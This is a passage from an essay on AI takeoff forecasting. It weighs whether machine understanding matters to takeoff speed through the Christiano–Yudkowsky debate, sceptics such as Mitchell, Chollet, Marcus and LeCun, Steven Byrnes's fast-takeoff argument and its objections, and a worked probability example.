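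Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is the human brain. It has much the same structure as a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answered in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that natural selection never favored skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies do select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should make small improvements steadily, leaving fewer for one big jump.

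The two arguments fit different views of understanding, though neither depends on whether machines understand anything. If a system with half a person's understanding is useful for something, companies will build and sell it, and growth will be gradual, as Christiano predicts. But companies will have nothing to sell before understanding is complete if partial understanding is useless.

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and found one about whether an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who started with even odds between their views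 should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and one contest result doesn't show that AI capability in general will jump.

### They lack something necessary

AI has gone through several cycles of excitement and disappointment since the 1950s. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames this partly on how little researchers understand about intelligence, and describes four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions. One is to assume that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She repeats a joke comparing this to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming to have made progress towards the Moon.

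Another fallacy comes from the words people use. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes a talk in which Mitchell gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. If we call this "reading", we may assume that the program does what human readers do. She also tentatively described intelligence as involving a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can generate expectations, which is close to what this field calls a world model. She warns against confident forecasts but does not predict a slowdown. Her point about narrow tasks is also somewhat weaker now than in 2021, because the same language models now do well on a very wide range of them.

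François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to expect slow growth. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reproduces its main points: intelligence depends on its situation, most human intelligence lies outside the brain in our civilisation, and our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising at a linear pace, like other scientific achievements. His argument would apply even to a machine that understood everything, because the same surroundings would slow it down.

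Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that capability can rise quickly without self-improvement, as it had just done in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about 25 hours of training. This is a good counterexample to the claim that capability always grows slowly, but a Go program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer. Chollet's bottleneck would still apply to subjects where the answers have to come from the outside world.

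Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun connect slow progress more directly to a lack of understanding. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the metrics that improved with larger models did not measure genuine comprehension. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory contact with the world, and the ability to plan. He proposes a design that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it rather than by predicting the next token.

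Someone can believe that AI lacks a key ingredient and still expect it to reach human level fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also put AGI about a decade away in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He listed weaknesses, such as the inability to keep learning after training, and expected researchers to fix them one by one. His forecast is about engineering problems, and reading it as a claim that machines don't understand would go too far.

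How long a slowdown lasts depends on whether current AI systems can help end it. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger form of the sceptical view, in which current systems lack something general intelligence needs and cannot invent the designs that would supply it. People would then have to invent them. If current systems can invent those designs, or do most of the work of inventing them, the slowdown would be short.

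### Predictions that have come due

Some forecasts based on machines' lack of understanding were specific enough to check. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Chatbots were answering questions about such situations correctly within about a year. Like Lenat, LeCun underestimated how much people's unstated knowledge affects what they write.

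Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Time horizons on METR's tasks then grew from minutes to hours, so the title was wrong as a forecast of capability. His complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better, since reliability on long tasks has lagged behind. In December 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

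Mitchell pointed to self-driving cars as a technology that had turned out much harder than many people expected. She was right about the delay, as driverless taxis arrived years later than companies had promised. But they now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the problem turned out to be solvable without a machine that understands the world as people do.

Optimistic forecasts can also be checked against their dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has begun, and the company's models reportedly still need people for the most important work on training.

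The sceptics' worst forecasting errors were about specific tasks they had named. This may be partly because it is easy to train a machine for a named task. If so, a machine's success at such a task, as with the Winograd schemas, is weak evidence that it understands.

### The undiscovered core

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models lack something essential, but expects a much faster takeoff than most of their supporters do. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls the missing thing a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff.)

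Byrnes's evidence for a compact core of intelligence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the rest of the body. That design has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, yet people with these brains invented farming, computers and rockets. So a fairly compact learning method can do all of this, and Byrnes thinks that language models use a different and weaker one. Groups of people can start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other intelligent being, but he expects that language models will never be able to.

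Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. When he hears something he doesn't understand, he notices and asks what it means, whereas a network trained by imitation learns to repeat it in the same context. Imitation gives a model a lot of human knowledge quickly, but he expects the gains to stop near the limits of what people already know. He sees general intelligence as the ability to work out what you don't know, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

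This difference is also why he expects that getting from a weak brain-like system to a superhuman one will take little research. A system that can't copy human knowledge has to build its own from nothing, so for a long time it will be worse than language models at everything people want, and few will pay attention to it. By the time it can do important things that language models can't, its designers will have solved almost every problem in the way of superhuman ability. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

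Byrnes guesses that this last stretch would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as requiring millions. He challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman despite hundreds of person-years of further effort. He can't think of one, since the owners of a human-level system could run it faster, make it larger and copy it a million times.

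Two more guesses shorten the takeoff. Byrnes thinks training a brain-like system would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or under $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so a small group with about ten data-centre chips could do it in a couple of weeks. He also expects a "neuroscience overhang", meaning that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up the details in some 100,000 existing papers, much as Bostrom's machine could suddenly make use of the world's libraries. Altogether, Byrnes expects at most two years between a system that seems irrelevant and superintelligence, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

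Byrnes's takeoff does not require AI that improves AI. *AI 2027* expects improvement to get steeply harder but research effort from AIs to grow even more steeply. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once someone finds the right method. His takeoff could therefore happen even if the returns to research on language models are far too low for an intelligence explosion. In 2025 he said it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but that nobody really knows.

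### Objections to a sudden discovery

In the comments on Byrnes's forecast, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that a weak and expensive version of brain-like AI would come first. To match top experts, it might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and a company with a huge data centre would pay for that. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

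Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means fast progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems. And he sees no reason developers couldn't combine the new method with imitation to get useful results earlier. Byrnes replied that adding imitation would hold the system back, just as a person who automatically repeated everything she heard would learn less.

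They disagree about Go as well. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman program takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A large company could manage that increase quickly. But he expects much lower returns when AI systems match top human experts in general, at about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median in his example, and a strongly superhuman one is 7.5 above it. At 1.2 per tenfold increase, that gap of 5.5 would take

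$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computation, which nobody could add in a few weeks. So the Go comparison supports Byrnes only if general intelligence improves with computation about as steeply as Go did.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps and keeps only what helps. If the brain's method contains 20 separate innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so engineers who had found only some of them should already have a working, weaker AI. Someone else replied that engineers copying the brain may find the parts in a different order. If you take apart a modern steam engine and copy it piece by piece, the copy may not run until you add the last piece, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

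Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he claims the bad period comes before it can do anything language models can't. This reply gets stronger as language models improve, because a new method then has to reach a higher level before anyone notices it, and less of its progress happens in public. The reply is weaker on cost, because new technologies are usually expensive at first and big companies are looking hard for anything that beats what they have.

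Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave a 10% chance of a smaller jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. He noted that people who expected a gradual takeoff had predicted enormous investment in AI beforehand, while those who expected a sudden one had not. He counts the investment that followed as roughly two-to-one evidence for gradual takeoff, which would cancel out the shift towards Yudkowsky's view caused by the Mathematical Olympiad.

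Another objection is that Byrnes's premise should lead him to expect takeoff later. One commenter argued that so many people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded, and that if those models are a dead end, we are back to waiting for neuroscientists to find a method they have sought for decades. One reply was that falling computing prices will let many more people try new ideas at the scale of a human lifetime's computation. A training run of roughly that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later.

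### Byrnes after the coding agents

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes kept his forecast but changed how he described it. He had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming general. He also admitted that, if forced to guess, he would have expected language models to be less capable than they are now.

Over thousands of years, people invented language, mathematics and science without outside help, building on what they already knew. Byrnes also doubts that millions of language models sealed in a box for as long, with a virtual world to explore, would do anything similar. A model can hold a new idea in its input for a while, but most of what it knows is in its weights, which stay fixed when people use it. Its developers could train it on its own conclusions, but he expects it would then absorb its mistakes along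 with its discoveries and gradually get worse.

OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't refute this, even if it is correct. Byrnes allowed that a model might invent a new mathematical concept, but he doubted that it could spend months exploring it and building others on it. OpenAI's model reportedly worked for only 88 hours. Byrnes also suggested a test that would be much easier to run than the sealed box. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, the coding agent Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. A model that learned such a language from its manual and then kept improving with practice would be good evidence against his view.

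### Understanding is not needed

A forecaster can model takeoff without deciding whether machines understand. The AI Futures Project's model includes research taste but has no term for understanding, so two people who disagree about whether machines understand can enter the same numbers and get the same dates.

Kokotajlo, who leads the project, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. In that scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. The project's new model, from December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the developers now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. This revision didn't require them to decide that machines understood less than they had thought.

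A forecaster can leave out understanding and still predict slow growth. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view in which AI could automate all of AI research and still need a decade or more to reach superintelligence. Progress would be slowed by diminishing returns, or by shortages of hardware and data that extra researchers can't easily relieve. Some versions also include a shortage of theoretical insight, which amounts to treating understanding as a bottleneck.

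Large surveys usually report dates and probabilities without asking what machines lack. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts, found that the median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel was divided on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by then, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI solved one 14 years before that deadline. This would count against the low estimates, but we can't count it against people who think machines lack understanding, because we don't know which experts thought so.

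Past forecasts give little reason to trust any of these groups on dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

### How much the question changes a forecast

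A forecaster who is unsure about understanding can still use it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the chance of a takeoff within five years is 0.1 if understanding is both needed and absent, and 0.5 otherwise. If $x$ is the probability that it is both, the forecast is

$$P = 0.1x + 0.5(1 - x) = 0.5 - 0.4x.$$

If there is a 0.5 chance that understanding is needed and an independent 0.6 chance that machines lack it, then $x = 0.3$ and the forecast is 38%.

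| What the forecaster believes | $x$ | Takeoff within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 that it is needed, 0.6 that it is absent | 0.3 | 38% |
| Certainly absent, 0.5 that it is needed | 0.5 | 30% |
| Certainly needed, 0.6 that it is absent | 0.6 | 26% |
| Certainly needed and certainly absent | 1 | 10% |
| Certainly present, or certainly not needed | 0 | 50% |

Proof that Searle is right and no machine understands anything would lower this forecaster's probability of a five-year takeoff by only 8 points, from 38% to 30%. That is still high enough to take seriously. Much of the public argument is about whether machines understand, but the answer has a large effect only on the forecasts of people who are already fairly sure that rapid growth needs understanding.

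The figure of 0.1 is the chance that someone finds the missing piece in time and a takeoff follows. If it were 0.7, the forecast would be $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 56\%$, and evidence that machines lack understanding would raise the forecast. Byrnes's dates suggest a low figure for the next five years and a much higher one for the next 25. The same belief about what machines lack can therefore make a forecaster think a takeoff is less likely in the short run but more likely in the long run.

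The calculation also assumes the two chances are independent, which depends on what the forecaster means by understanding. If someone uses the word for whatever AI research requires and machines still can't do, "needed" and "absent" are linked by definition. With the same chances of 0.5 and 0.6, $x$ could be as high as 0.5, which gives 30%. Someone who thinks machines have probably acquired the kinds of understanding that research needs, and lack only the kinds it doesn't, could put $x$ as low as 0.1, which gives 46%.
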